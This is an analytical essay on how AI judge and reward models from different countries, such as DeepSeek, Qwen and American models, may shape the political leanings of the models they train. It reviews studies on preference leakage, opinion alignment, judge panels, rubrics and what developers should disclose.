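DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V3 partly on the model's own judgments. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the company used constitutional AI, a method introduced by Anthropic in which a model judges answers against written principles, for general tasks where software can't check the answers. DeepSeek-V3's own votes provided the feedback. The report credits this with a significant improvement in subjective evaluations and describes the added principles as a way to steer the model in a chosen direction, but its section on the method doesn't say what the principles were.

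If DeepSeek's general training included questions about Taiwan's status, the model's own votes probably helped determine which answers it learned to give. A Chinese company combined an American method with a Chinese judge, and the judge and the student had the same national origin by design.

A model that judges itself can't acquire a foreign leaning from its judge, but it could strengthen one it already has. Suppose it gives answer A 60% of the time, and its judging multiplies the odds of A by 1.5 in each round of training. The share rises to 69% after one round and 77% after two. This example is hypothetical, and nobody has shown that it happened at DeepSeek. A model's votes as a judge may not match its own answers, and the written principles could counteract the leaning.

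Other developers use judges from abroad. For the Swiss model in *Apertus*, Qwen3-32B scored answers against the charter and ranked the five best against one another. This is probably the clearest real case of a judge from one country shaping how a model from another handles divisive questions. To learn whether the judge's origin affected the model, the team would need to train a second version of Apertus with the same charter and a judge from another country.

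A judge's origin can also be mixed, as with the Chinese models that Japanese companies retrained. The multilingual judges in *M-Prometheus* (2025) are all fine-tuned from Alibaba's Qwen2.5, and results from Christian and colleagues suggest these judges may have kept some of Qwen's values.

Using related models throughout development can also make a leaning harder to notice. In *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 each answered 30,000 prompts. The researchers trained a separate student model on each set of answers, then used the same three models to judge the students. The judges often favoured the students trained on their own answers.

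The study's leakage score measures how much better a student does with its related judge than with the other judge. For students built on Mistral, the score averaged 23.6% for the pairing of GPT-4o and Gemini. In a symmetrical case, each student would win about 62% of comparisons under its related judge and 38% under the other. The score for the pairing of GPT-4o and Llama was close to zero, at −0.1%.

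All three judges were American, so the result can't show whether nationality matters. But the bias was greater on subjective questions, and political questions are similar. If a developer uses the same model to write the training text and grade the trained model, the grader may treat a leaning the trained model inherited from that text as a sign of quality.

### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have trained copies of one model under judges from different countries and compared the copies' politics. Törnberg and colleagues tested political feedback without a judge. Christian and colleagues compared reward models, not the political views of models trained with them. Kim and Choi used judges built on American and Chinese models, but to transmit preferences the researchers had chosen.

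A decisive experiment would start with one student model and a fixed set of answer pairs. The student should come from outside the judges' model families so that the hidden route doesn't confound the result. A French base model from Mistral would be one option, but Mistral shifted least in response to partisan feedback, so the effect might be harder to detect.

Each pair would contain two competent, factually accurate answers that take opposite sides. The questions should cover territorial disputes such as Taiwan, domestic issues such as taxes, and some uncontested subjects for comparison. If the student rarely takes one side, people could write the answers for that side, since DPO can learn from text the student didn't produce. The judges would choose the better answer in each pair without knowing who wrote either one, and would see each pair in both orders and in both English and Chinese.

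Researchers should compare the judges' verdicts before training any models. If American and Chinese judges choose the same winner in nearly every pair, the training sets will be nearly identical, and the student models trained on them will probably differ little. If the verdicts do differ, they could train a copy of the same student on each judge's choices, keeping everything else the same.

| Copies to compare | What their difference would reflect |
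|---|---|
| Same judge, different random seeds | Chance variation in training |
| Two judges from the same country | Chance and differences between developers |
| Two judges from different countries | All of these, plus any effect of origin |
| Judges from different countries, no political questions in training | Indirect effects, including any hidden transfer |

Suppose copies trained under the same judge disagree on 4% of new political questions, copies trained under two judges from one country disagree on 18%, and copies trained under judges from different countries disagree on 25%. Origin could then explain at most about 7 points of the 25%, and the difference between developers would matter more. The researchers would also need to measure which way the answers moved, because more disagreement alone doesn't show that the Chinese judges moved their copies towards Beijing's positions.

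The number of judges matters more than the number of questions. With three judges from each country, there are 20 ways to split the six evenly between the two countries, so a perfect separation in either direction would arise by chance 10% of the time. With four from each country, there are 70 ways, and the chance falls to about 3%. Each judge should come from a different company and have a different base model, since two judges built on Qwen would hardly be independent.

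The students should answer in both Chinese and English as well. Törnberg and colleagues found that when the feedback identified each user's party, a Mistral model learned to give Democrats and Republicans different answers to about 19% to 24% of new questions. A student might likewise learn to favour Beijing's position only in Chinese, which a test only in English would miss.

People who don't know which judge trained which copy should classify at least a sample of the answers. Models could help classify the rest, since the American and Chinese judges that Guey and colleagues used almost always agreed on what position an answer took. None of the models that supplied the training verdicts should classify answers.

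Finally, the researchers would need to train at more than one strength and with more than one mixture of questions. If they found no difference after gentle training, it might mean that the feedback had hardly changed the students. A training set of only political questions would show whether a judge's leaning can pass to a student. A set with 3% political questions would better indicate whether this happens in ordinary development.

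The computing needs would be manageable. Eight judges with five repetitions each would require 40 trained copies for each strength and mixture, and Törnberg and colleagues trained their larger copies in pairs on two data-centre GPUs. Assembling the answer pairs would probably be harder, because people in Beijing and Taipei would have to agree that two opposing answers about Taiwan were equally well written and equally accurate.

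## Whose opinions a judge's verdicts represent

Training copies of one model under judges from different countries could show that a Chinese judge moves a model in a different direction from an American one, but not whose opinions the model moved towards. A Chinese judge's verdicts might match the position of China's government, the opinions of the Chinese public, the policy of the company that built the judge, or none of these. The same is true of an American or French judge. A judge's constituency is the group whose opinions its verdicts in effect represent.

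Whose opinions a judge represents may depend on more than who built it. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) put 100 questions on topics sensitive in China to DeepSeek-R1 and several comparison models. R1's answers differed significantly from the comparison models' answers, but a copy of R1 hosted on Amazon's cloud service showed no significant difference. Most of the comparison models were Western, so the result shows only that Amazon's copy answered more like Western models. Even so, two judges with the same name could represent different people's opinions.

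The language of the prompt also affects a model's answers. *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026) tested models that handle both images and text. It found state-aligned framing in 15.98% of responses to Chinese prompts and 5.85% of responses to English ones. The increase was similar across model families.

### Comparing a judge with several populations

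A researcher can find out whose opinions a judge represents by taking contested questions from public opinion polls and checking whose answers the judge's verdicts match. GlobalOpinionQA, a collection of cross-national surveys, is one source of such questions. In a sample given in *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (2026), 78% of Argentinians and 54% of Mexicans approved of the United States restoring diplomatic relations with Cuba.

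Comparing how well a judge matches two publics requires both publics' answers to the same questions, which rules out a lot of data. *A Cross-Cultural Comparison of LLM-based Public Opinion Simulation* (2025) uses an American election survey with questions about gun control and immigration, and a Chinese survey, Zuobiao, with questions about capitalism and teaching children the traditional classics. Each survey can show how well a judge matches one public, but the two scores aren't comparable.

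For each question, the researcher writes pairs of equally good answers on opposite sides. The judge compares each pair in both orders, and the researcher records how often it prefers the "yes" answer. A public also has a percentage in favour, taken from the survey. A government has a single position, so it counts as 0% or 100%. The usual measure of agreement is:

$$A = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q \in Q}\left(1 - \frac{W(J_q, P_q)}{N_q - 1}\right)$$

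Here J and P are the judge's and the population's shares for each option on question q, and N is the number of options. W is the Wasserstein distance, the least movement of probability that makes the two sets of shares identical, where movement is the amount of probability multiplied by the number of steps it moves. Moving 20% from "strongly agree" to "agree" adds 0.2 to W, while moving it three steps to "strongly disagree" adds 0.6. With two options, W is the difference between the two "yes" shares.

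In the following invented example, a company in country Y built the judge.

| Invented question | Judge prefers "yes" | Public of X | Public of Y | Government of Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the disputed island belong to Y? | 80% | 30% | 85% | 100% |
| Should same-sex couples be able to marry? | 75% | 65% | 35% | 0% |
| Should the retirement age rise? | 60% | 40% | 20% | 100% |
| Should the death penalty be legal? | 30% | 55% | 70% | 100% |
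| **Judge's agreement (A)** | | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.49 |
| **Questions on which the judge takes the same side** | | 1 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 2 of 4 |

On average, the judge agrees best with the public of the other country, X. On the island question alone, it agrees best with Y's public (0.95), followed by Y's government (0.80) and X's public (0.50). The average hides this question, where the judge's origin seems to matter most.

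The last row gives yet another answer, because the judge sides with Y's government more often than with either public. If a developer trains only on winning answers, this count may be more informative than A.

A also rewards indecision. Because X's public is divided, a judge that tossed a coin would score 0.88 with that public, while one that always sided with the majority would score only 0.63.

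Some countries' public opinion is also easier to match than others'. Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2025), in *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, account for this by also measuring how closely the average opinion across all countries matches each country's. DeepSeek-R1's answers were close to Chilean opinion, but the world average was closer, so R1's high score is not evidence that it matches Chilean opinion in particular.

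Survey answers are an imperfect standard for verdicts, because a person who opposes the death penalty may still think the answer defending it is better written. PRISM, a dataset of conversations with chatbots, avoids this problem by recording how people rated the replies and where they live. In one example, a Mexican user asked about Israel using nuclear weapons in Gaza, then gave 79 to a reply that there was no evidence of such a plan and 60 to a refusal. Surveys may also be less reliable where criticising the government is risky, because people may give the official position instead of their own.

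Researchers often check judges against only one group of people. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) tested 54 judges against North American annotators and acknowledges that the annotators' culture may have influenced their ratings. That influence matters less for its question-answering tasks than it would for politics. Lee and colleagues recommend reporting a judge's agreement with each reference pool separately. Their image collection includes 266 items that both pools rated high or both rated low. A judge that gets these wrong is probably bad at rating in general rather than biased toward one country's taste.

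### Which Americans reward models match

Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, applied a test of this kind to seven open reward models. The questions came from OpinionQA, which has answers to 493 survey questions from 60 groups of Americans. Elle gave each reward model a question with one of the possible answers, repeated this for every answer, and converted the scores into shares:

$$P(c|q) = \frac{e^{r(q,c)}}{\sum_{k} e^{r(q,k)}}$$

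Here r(q, c) is the score for answer c to question q. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 become shares of 67%, 24% and 9%. Elle then used the same agreement formula to measure how closely these shares matched each group's answers.

The models were closest to people from the American South and people with less formal education. People with incomes below $30,000 also ranked high, while some religious groups and people with more extreme political views ranked low. The seven models ranked the groups fairly similarly, with an average rank correlation of 0.67, but showed almost no consistency in whether they matched citizens or non-citizens better (0.05).

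These rankings may be weaker evidence of the models' leanings than they seem. If a reward model gives all the answers similar scores, its shares will be nearly even, so it will match groups whose members disagree among themselves and be a poor match for any group that mostly gives the same answer. That could explain why people with extreme views ranked low, though Elle's results don't establish it.

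The scale of a model's scores also affects its agreement. If another model gave the three answers 6, 3 and 0, the shares would be 95%, 5% and 0%, although both models rank the answers identically. This may be one reason that overall agreement varied so much between models, from 0.732 for Beaver to 0.930 for Pythia-7B on PRISM. Elle didn't compare developers' countries, and the agreement figures show no obvious pattern by country. Beaver comes from a group at Peking University, but Ultra, from the Chinese group OpenBMB, came third with 0.887.

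Elle argues that a consistent ranking of groups matters because training depends on relative scores. But those scores compare answers, not how closely a judge matches each group. Two reward models could both match Southerners better than Northerners and still rank answers about immigration differently.

Elle also tried to change the reward models' opinions through prompts, which described a person from the target group, told the model to answer as a member of that group, or included a survey question about group membership with the answer filled in. The effects were small (0.064 to 0.148), and most models matched the target group better without the prompt. Language models respond more readily to such prompts. In Liu and colleagues' study, telling models to answer as a Chinese person raised their average agreement with the Chinese public from 0.812 to 0.836. Reward models' opinions may therefore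 be harder to change with a prompt, although Elle's models date from 2024 or earlier.

### Reward models and opinion across countries

An earlier paper, *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation* (Ryan, Held and Yang, 2024), compared models before and after their developers trained them to be assistants, using 245 questions that people in seven countries had answered. Training shifted Meta's Llama 2 towards American opinions relative to those of some other countries. Before training, it agreed with Americans 1.4 percentage points more than with Chinese people, and afterwards 3.1 points more. The gap between Americans and Jordanians grew from 0.3 to 4.5 points. Llama 2 was 2.5 points closer to Nigerians than to Americans before training, and 3.5 points closer to Americans afterwards. Its agreement with Americans relative to Germans, Brazilians and Australians changed little.

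The other assistants in the study showed similar trends, including two built on a base model from France's Mistral. Those two learned from the preferences of GPT-4, an American judge, but this may not explain the trend, because Llama 2's assistant version learned from human feedback and moved in the same direction. The developers had also trained these models on example conversations, mostly in English, which could have had the same effect.

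Ryan and colleagues also directly tested Starling, a reward model that learned from GPT-4's preferences. They had it score answers to 554 questions from Reddit about countries, such as which has the best flag, inserting the names of 181 countries into the same answer. Starling ranked the United States above 99.4% of the others. Its ranking of 21 countries correlated closely with Americans' favourability ratings in Gallup polls (0.926 for 2017 and 0.849 for 2023).

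The researchers compared Starling only with American opinion, so its apparent match with Americans may not be specific to them. Its ranking, with Britain, Canada and Japan near the top and North Korea at the bottom, might also describe opinion in Germany or Australia. To show that Starling represents Americans in particular, the researchers would need to find that it matches them better than it matches other publics.

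The language model trained with Starling did not adopt Starling's ranking of countries. Its preferences resembled those of other models built on the same Mistral base. Ryan and colleagues suggest that the training prompts included no questions about countries, so Starling's preferences could not influence the model's answers. A judge can therefore clearly represent one group's opinions without passing them on to the model it trains.

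Later work on reward models offers some evidence of differences by origin, but it concerns language more than opinion. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) found that a reward model based on Alibaba's Qwen scored answers most consistently when the prompts were in Chinese, while those based on Llama and Gemma were most consistent in English. The study suggests that the main language of each model's pretraining text explains the difference.

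The models' own survey answers provide little evidence that they represent their home publics. Liu and colleagues compared eight models' answers to 144 World Values Survey questions with public opinion in 66 countries. The table shows the models' agreement with the Chinese and German publics when the questions were in English.

| Model | Chinese public | German public |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (US) | 0.835 | 0.883 |
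| Qwen2.5 (China) | 0.827 | 0.854 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (China) | 0.817 | 0.854 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (China) | 0.795 | 0.828 |

GPT-5 was closer to Chinese opinion than any of the Chinese models, and all three Chinese models were closer to German opinion than to Chinese. The differences are small. The researchers asked each model to state percentages for the possible answers, so the models' knowledge of public opinion may have affected the results. The researchers measured the models' stances rather than their verdicts.

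Czolgowski and Iyasele (2026) found the same lack of home advantage in three smaller models from the United States, Poland and China in *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models*. The worst match between any model and any country's people was between the Chinese model, Qwen3-4B, and Chinese people. Qwen3-4B was also by far the smallest of the three models, which may explain part of its poor result.

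A judge's verdicts may still represent the Chinese government's positions, which researchers usually test for separately. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026), for instance, uses 30 questions on subjects such as Tiananmen Square and Taiwan to score how closely answers follow those positions. A model could score high on that test and still be far from Chinese public opinion on divorce or religion. To tell whose views a judge's verdicts represent, researchers would need to compare the same verdicts with both the public's opinions and the government's positions.

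### Pluralism and even-handedness

People disagree about whether representing one group's opinions is a fault in a judge. Buyl and colleagues argue that it need not be, because what counts as neutral depends on culture and ideology. They draw on the political theorist Chantal Mouffe, who argues that a democracy should let rival viewpoints compete openly rather than suppress political differences. On this view, a range of models with different politics is healthier than a single model presented as neutral, and users should weigh a model's ideology alongside its cost and accuracy.

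Others hold that a judge can treat all sides fairly. Anthropic trains Claude to be politically even-handed, and OpenAI publishes its own measure of political bias. On this view, a judge can be fair without finding the one neutral answer about Taiwan, as long as it applies the same standards whichever side an answer takes. Researchers can test for that by reversing the sides, as *Poli-Bias* did with countries.

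Political differences among models don't settle whether an even-handed model is possible, though Buyl and colleagues offer them as support for their view of neutrality. Nineteen models could all lean in different directions even if an even-handed one were possible.

The two ideals call for different verdicts. If two answers about the invented island are equally good, an even-handed judge should choose each side about half the time, while a judge that represents Y's public should choose the "yes" answer 85% of the time. A developer has to decide which kind of judge it wants, and it can't decide that from a high agreement score.

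Representation is also hard to preserve in training, because reinforcement learning can magnify a judge's preferences. A reward model that predicts an 85% preference for "yes" scores that answer about 1.73 points higher than "no". In the idealised formula, β is larger when the penalty for changing the student model is weaker. A student that starts evenly divided ends up saying "yes" 85% of the time when β is 1, which matches the public, 97% when β is 2, and more than 99.9% when β is 5. A judge that represents Y's public perfectly could therefore train a model that almost never expresses the view of the other 15%.

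Pluralists need to explain how a variety of models helps users who don't choose the judge. The developer usually picks it, and users may never learn which model it was. Pluralists also need the models to differ in ways that match differences among people. In the study by Liu and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1 matched opinion in the United States and Chile best and opinion in Egypt and Myanmar worst, much as GPT-4 and other models did. Adding another model with this pattern would do little to represent Egyptian opinion.

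Buyl and colleagues suggest that governments might encourage home-grown models, especially where people speak languages with little training text. But the results for Qwen and DeepSeek show that a model doesn't necessarily represent the people of the country where it was built. A government that pays for a model may want it to represent the government's views, and a national model can neglect minorities, such as Uyghurs in China. When Czolgowski and Iyasele retrained the Polish model to match five poorly represented groups, its overall bias fell by 16.8%, but the worst-matched groups changed from elderly Americans to elderly Chinese people.

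Defenders of even-handedness have to explain who decides which views are legitimate. A judge can't give equal weight to every claim, since some are false, and people disagree about which questions are contested and which are factual. An even-handed judge therefore needs a list of legitimate positions, which its developer will usually write.

People with no home-built model are in principle better served by even-handed judges, because a judge from any country could treat their views fairly. But the judge must also understand them. Ryan and colleagues had models guess a secret word from conversations in different kinds of English. After one round of training on example conversations, a Mistral model's accuracy rose by 29.3 percentage points for American speakers, but only 20.3 for Nigerian and 15.2 for Indian speakers. The exam-question judges that Zhou and colleagues tested were least accurate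 in Swahili and Yoruba. If a judge misses the point of a Nigerian's argument, it may mark the argument down without objecting to the opinion, and a test that presents both sides in American English would not detect this.

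## Choosing, combining and instructing judges

After deciding whose opinions its judge should represent, a developer still has to make the judge's verdicts match those opinions. The developer can hide information from the judge, write rules for it, combine it with judges from other countries, or refer difficult questions to people. These methods correct different faults, and several replace the judge's political choices with the developer's.

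### Hiding the author

Hiding the author's identity is the easiest remedy. In the AlphaGalileo press release, Germani and Spitale advise removing phrases such as "written by a person from X" from the prompt. They also suggest running an evaluation with and without the source and treating any change in the result as a warning. Removing the author's details would prevent large score reductions like those DeepSeek applied to some texts credited to a Chinese author.

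Blinding works only if the text doesn't reveal the author. An essay may mention the writer's home town, and an AI model's answer may have a recognisable style. Awuni and colleagues found that judges assigned about twice as much probability per token to text from their own model family as to text from other families, a difference that deleting a name from the prompt doesn't remove.

Blinding also doesn't remove disagreement about content, such as DeepSeek's low ratings of Grok's unsigned statements on Taiwan. Hiding country names in *Poli-Bias* changed the judges' bias scores very little. In *Geopolitical biases in LLMs*, models compared British and American accounts of history. Without country labels, GPT-4o-mini chose the American account 76% of the time and Qwen 61%. With labels, GPT-4o-mini's figure rose to 91%, while Qwen switched mostly to calling both accounts equally correct (73%,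 up from 9%). Removing the labels would therefore bring these two judges closer, but a 15-point gap would remain.

### Writing rules for the judge

A general instruction to be fair has little effect. When models in the same study were told to be unbiased about events involving the United States and China, Llama called both accounts correct more often (52.4%, up from 42.9%) and Qwen did so less often (33.3%, down from 38.1%). These are changes of four and two answers out of 42.

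A rubric, which is a list of scoring criteria, gives the judge less room for interpretation. *PRBench* (2025) had judges check responses to professional tasks against criteria written by experts. OpenAI's o4-mini agreed with the experts about as well as the experts agreed with each other (Cohen's kappa of 0.603 and 0.589). But whether a response meets a criterion is a descriptive verdict. If a rubric awards a point for saying that Taiwan has its own elected government, its writer has already decided that saying so deserves a point, and an American and a Chinese judge can easily agree on whether an answer says it.

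Much of the agreement between judges may come from a shared rubric. Song, Zheng and Xu (2026), in *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus*, had three American models score responses to 100 writing tasks, half in English and half in Chinese. When each judge wrote its own rubric, the judges' scores correlated at only about 0.24. Giving them the same five headings, such as content and style, restored 62% of the total agreement, even though each judge still wrote its own criteria under each heading.

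Judges can agree and still miss the same fact. Gemini and Claude gave an investment pitch for a tutoring company in China 9.9 and 9.3 out of 10, although China had banned that kind of business in 2021. The researchers then made the judges recall relevant knowledge before writing a rubric. Claude's score fell to 6.5 and GPT-5.1 gave 3.7, but Gemini stayed at 9.9. Across the study, this method raised the correlation between judges by 0.22 in education and 0.27 in academic writing, but lowered it by 0.06 in literature. Contested political questions may be more like literature, since better-informed people still disagree about them.

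Clearer wording can also make judges agree more with each other without making them agree more with people. In *Agreement Without Alignment*, Han and Kim (2026) had Claude Opus 5.5 rewrite the rubric clauses on which five judges from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google disagreed most. On a set of news summaries, this raised agreement between the judges from 0.577 to 0.646 on Krippendorff's alpha. Rewriting the same number of other clauses resulted in 0.572, so the gain depended on which clauses were rewritten. Agreement with human experts hardly changed, going from 0.501 to 0.494. On medical conversations and chatbot dialogues, the method did not significantly improve either kind of agreement.

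Han and Kim explain that their procedure had no information about which reading of an unclear clause the human raters had in mind. A political rubric would have the same problem. An editor could rewrite "the answer should be balanced" as "gives both governments' positions equal space" or "gives most space to the position most countries hold". Either version might make judges more consistent, but the two would reward different answers about Taiwan.

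Broad rules avoid some of these disputes by leaving more for the judge to interpret. Swiss residents almost unanimously endorsed the Apertus charter's general principles, but Qwen then had to interpret them. More specific rules would have left less to interpret, but would probably have won less support.

The best evidence on judges of mixed origin comes from tasks that aren't political. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) tested six American and four Chinese models. In one task, the judges compared 600 answers to difficult exam questions with the correct answers. Detailed instructions made the judges stricter, and wrongly accepted answers fell from 81.3% to 52.4% of their errors. But the choice of model mattered more. On the 47 most ambiguous items, changing only the prompt's level of detail changed the verdict 17.5% of the time on average,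 while changing only the model changed it 36.5% of the time.

The study didn't compare American models with Chinese ones as groups. There appears to be no published test of whether a detailed rubric makes American and Chinese judges' verdicts on contested political questions more similar.

### Mixing judges from different countries

A developer could instead let judges from several countries vote. Suppose two American judges each prefer answer A with probability 0.9 and a Chinese judge prefers it with probability 0.2. If they vote independently, A wins when both American judges choose it, or when one of them does and the Chinese judge agrees:

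$$P(\text{A wins}) = 0.9^2 + 2(0.9 \times 0.1)(0.2) = 0.846$$

With one American and two Chinese judges, the same reasoning gives:

$$P(\text{A wins}) = 0.2^2 + 2(0.2 \times 0.8)(0.9) = 0.328$$

Both panels are international, but they usually choose opposite answers. A has a 90% chance of winning with a single American judge, and still has an 84.6% chance with a panel of two American judges and one Chinese judge. The developer's choice of judges therefore also determines whose views the panel represents.

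The result is more pronounced if judges from the same country tend to vote the same way. The table shows A's chance of winning in the two extreme cases.

| Panel | All votes independent | Judges from the same country always agree |
|---|---|---|
| Two American, one Chinese | 84.6% | 90% |
| One American, two Chinese | 32.8% | 20% |

Splitting the panel evenly between the two countries doesn't balance the verdicts either. With two judges from each country voting independently, A wins 29.9% of the time, B wins 12.5%, and the panel ties 57.6% of the time. A wins more often because the American judges in this example prefer A more strongly than the Chinese judges prefer B.

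Real judges are far from independent, even when they come from different countries. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested six American models, two Chinese ones and one French one. In the main test, they had to say whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli measured how strongly the judges' errors correlated, using the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer, and converted this into a number of independent votes:

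$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\bar{\phi}} = \frac{9}{1 + 8 \times 0.391} \approx 2.18$$

Here k is the number of judges and φ̄ is the average correlation between their errors. At this level of correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would provide only about 2.6 independent votes. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, which would be expected less than once if their errors were independent. The panel's accuracy was 72.0%, almost the same as the 71.8% of its best member, Qwen3-32B.

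*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports a similar problem on preference data, where ten judges were equivalent to between 2.89 and 3.51 independent votes, depending on the dataset. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found that a panel's size matters less than whether its members make the same errors. None of these studies tested contested political items. American and Chinese judges might be less correlated than usual on such items, which would make a mixed panel more informative but would also make the choice of its members more important.

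Panels can still reduce the effect of individual models' quirks. When Vaugrante and Hagendorff combined three judges based on different models, the average deviation from human ratings fell by 35% for toxicity and 37% for sentiment.

The make-up of a panel also affects ordinary comparisons. Awuni and colleagues started with a balanced panel of two American and two Chinese model families. Switching to a panel in which one judge shared a family with one of the models being compared changed the outcome in 18.5% of comparisons. Dropping one family from the balanced panel changed the outcome in between 2.2% and 13.4%.

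There is some evidence that Chinese and Western judges score political news differently. In *Geopolitical Parallax* (2025), Chinese models scored coverage of Palestine slightly higher than Western models did for novelty (by 0.041 on a scale from 0 to 1) and descriptiveness (by 0.028). Chinese models also gave articles about the United States lower overall scores than Western models gave articles about China. The second comparison is weaker evidence because the articles differed as well as the judges.

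### Turning several verdicts into one

Majority voting exaggerates the difference between panels. In the example, averaging the judges' probabilities gives A 67% on the panel with two American judges and 43% on the panel with two Chinese judges, a gap of 24 points, compared with 52 under majority voting. Training on these averages would preserve information about how divided the panel was.

Some methods treat disagreement as an error to remove. *LLM-FACETS* (2026), an evaluation framework, reports each judge's score and the spread between them, which helps identify items that may be contested. But it also flags "rogue judges" whose scores are statistical outliers. In a panel of four American judges and one Chinese judge, the outlier on a question about Taiwan could well be the Chinese one. Removing it would make the panel more consistent but reduce the range of people it represents.

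*UDA* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adjusted the scores of seven Chinese and three American judges to bring them closer to the panel's consensus. This reduced the spread between judges by up to 63.4%. On 100 open-ended prompts, it also raised the average correlation with human preferences from 0.65 to 0.81, so following the consensus seems to help with general tasks. But the researchers warn that if most judges share a bias, the consensus will be a "bias average". On a question about Taiwan, the consensus of these ten judges would mostly reflect the seven Chinese models.

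Developers can save money by using fewer judges per item. *CyclicJudge* (2026) proposes rotating judges so that each item gets one judge and each judge handles an equal share. Consistent differences between the judges then cancel out in a benchmark's average score. They still affect individual items, so a training set scored this way might reward Beijing's position on one question about Taiwan and Taipei's on the next.

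Social choice theory, which studies how to turn a group's rankings into a decision, offers other rules. Suppose seven judges rank three answers. Answer A calls Taiwan part of China, B calls it a sovereign country, and C describes both positions.

| Judges | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | A | C | B |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 2 | C | B | A |

If the answer with the most first choices wins, A wins with three. But in head-to-head votes, A would lose to both B and C by four to three, and C would beat B by five to two. The head-to-head rule therefore favours C, the compromise, which suits a developer that wants an even-handed judge but not one that wants to represent a public that mostly prefers A. Neither rule prevents a developer from adding three more judges fine-tuned from the same model, which would give one set of opinions three extra votes.

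The developer could also let a group of citizens study the evidence, discuss it, and agree on the charter or on how much weight each judge should have. The rules would then have more legitimacy than if the developer wrote them alone, but the process takes time, and somebody must decide who takes part. A group from Taipei and a group from Beijing would probably write different charters, and a model would still have to interpret whichever one the developer used.

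### Using people as a check

To report how well a judge agrees with several publics, a developer needs ratings from each of them. Asking a model to play a typical American or Chinese person isn't a reliable substitute. In the study by Lee and colleagues, such personas only partly reproduced the two groups' tastes. Ratings from other judge models aren't a substitute either. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) argues that judges can agree closely with one another and still disagree with people. It also found that rescaling a judge's scores to fit human ratings made the scores less accurate when fewer than about 40 to 80 items had human ratings.

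A basic check would cost a modest £1,500 or so for each public, before recruitment fees. This assumes 300 pairs of political answers, 15 raters for each pair and two minutes for each comparison. The number of raters and the pay, an average of £9.95 an hour, come from Vaugrante and Hagendorff's toxicity test, which collected 15 ratings for each sentence. AI judges are far cheaper. Han and Kim paid $237 for about 130,000 verdicts, or less than a fifth of a cent each, compared with about 33p for each human rating in this estimate. Recruiting representative raters might be harder than paying them, particularly in countries where criticising the government is risky.

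People could also judge the contested items while a model judges the rest, but it is hard to decide which items to send them. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends showing the judge each pair in both orders and, if the verdict changes, either declaring a tie or asking a person. Asking a person would be expensive with the judges that Awuni and colleagues tested, because even the most consistent of them, Qwen, reversed its verdict on 42.1% of pairs. The check would also miss a judge with a firm political lean, because a judge that always prefers Beijing's position on Taiwan gives the same verdict in either order.

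Having people review the items on which a mixed panel disagrees would catch some of these cases, but it would miss a lean that the whole panel shares. Even when Kohli's panels were unanimous, they matched the majority of people only 90.9% of the time.

A list of contested topics doesn't depend on the judges' behaviour, so it could catch both kinds of lean. If 3% of 100,000 training comparisons concerned topics on the list, people would have to judge 3,000 comparisons, which at the same rates would take 1,500 hours and cost about £15,000. However, someone has to write the list, and the raters' views then decide the verdicts on everything on it. Using only American raters would bring back the problem the developer was trying to solve.

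### Declining to choose

Judges can also be allowed to abstain, but that option alone isn't enough because models use it so unevenly. When comparing American and Chinese accounts of history, GPT-4o-mini never abstained, while Llama and Qwen did so almost half the time. In a panel of these three, GPT-4o-mini would often cast the only vote, usually for the American account.

The developer could make the judge abstain by giving both answers equal scores or by leaving contested pairs out of the training set. Equal scores don't push the student model towards either answer, so it tends to keep its existing preference, which may be strong if it has learned from a great deal of state media. Training on other political subjects could also change its answers on the omitted subjects, as Törnberg and colleagues found with Qwen.

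### What to disclose about a judge

Few researchers publish enough to show whether any of this matters for their results. According to an analysis that Vaugrante and Hagendorff cite, fewer than 8% of language-generation studies that use an AI judge explicitly check it against human judgement. A developer that uses a judge on contested material should disclose:

- The judge's exact version, the base model its developer started from, and the service that hosts it, since a copy on another company's servers may behave differently.
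- The full prompt and any rubric or charter, along with who wrote them and in what language.
- Whether the judge could see who wrote each answer, and how often its verdict changed when the answers swapped places.
- For a panel, its members, their weights and the voting rule, as well as how many outcomes change when one member leaves.
- The judge's agreement with each reference pool on contested items, reported separately from its overall agreement.
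- How many items the developer omitted or sent to people, how it selected them, and which countries the people came from.

The Apertus team met part of this standard by naming its judge and publishing the charter and the scoring method. But DeepSeek's account of how V3 judged its own answers leaves out the principles V3 used.

Awuni and colleagues point out that measurements like theirs could help someone assemble a panel that favours a particular model family. They plan to publish their data anyway, because other researchers could use it to detect such a panel.
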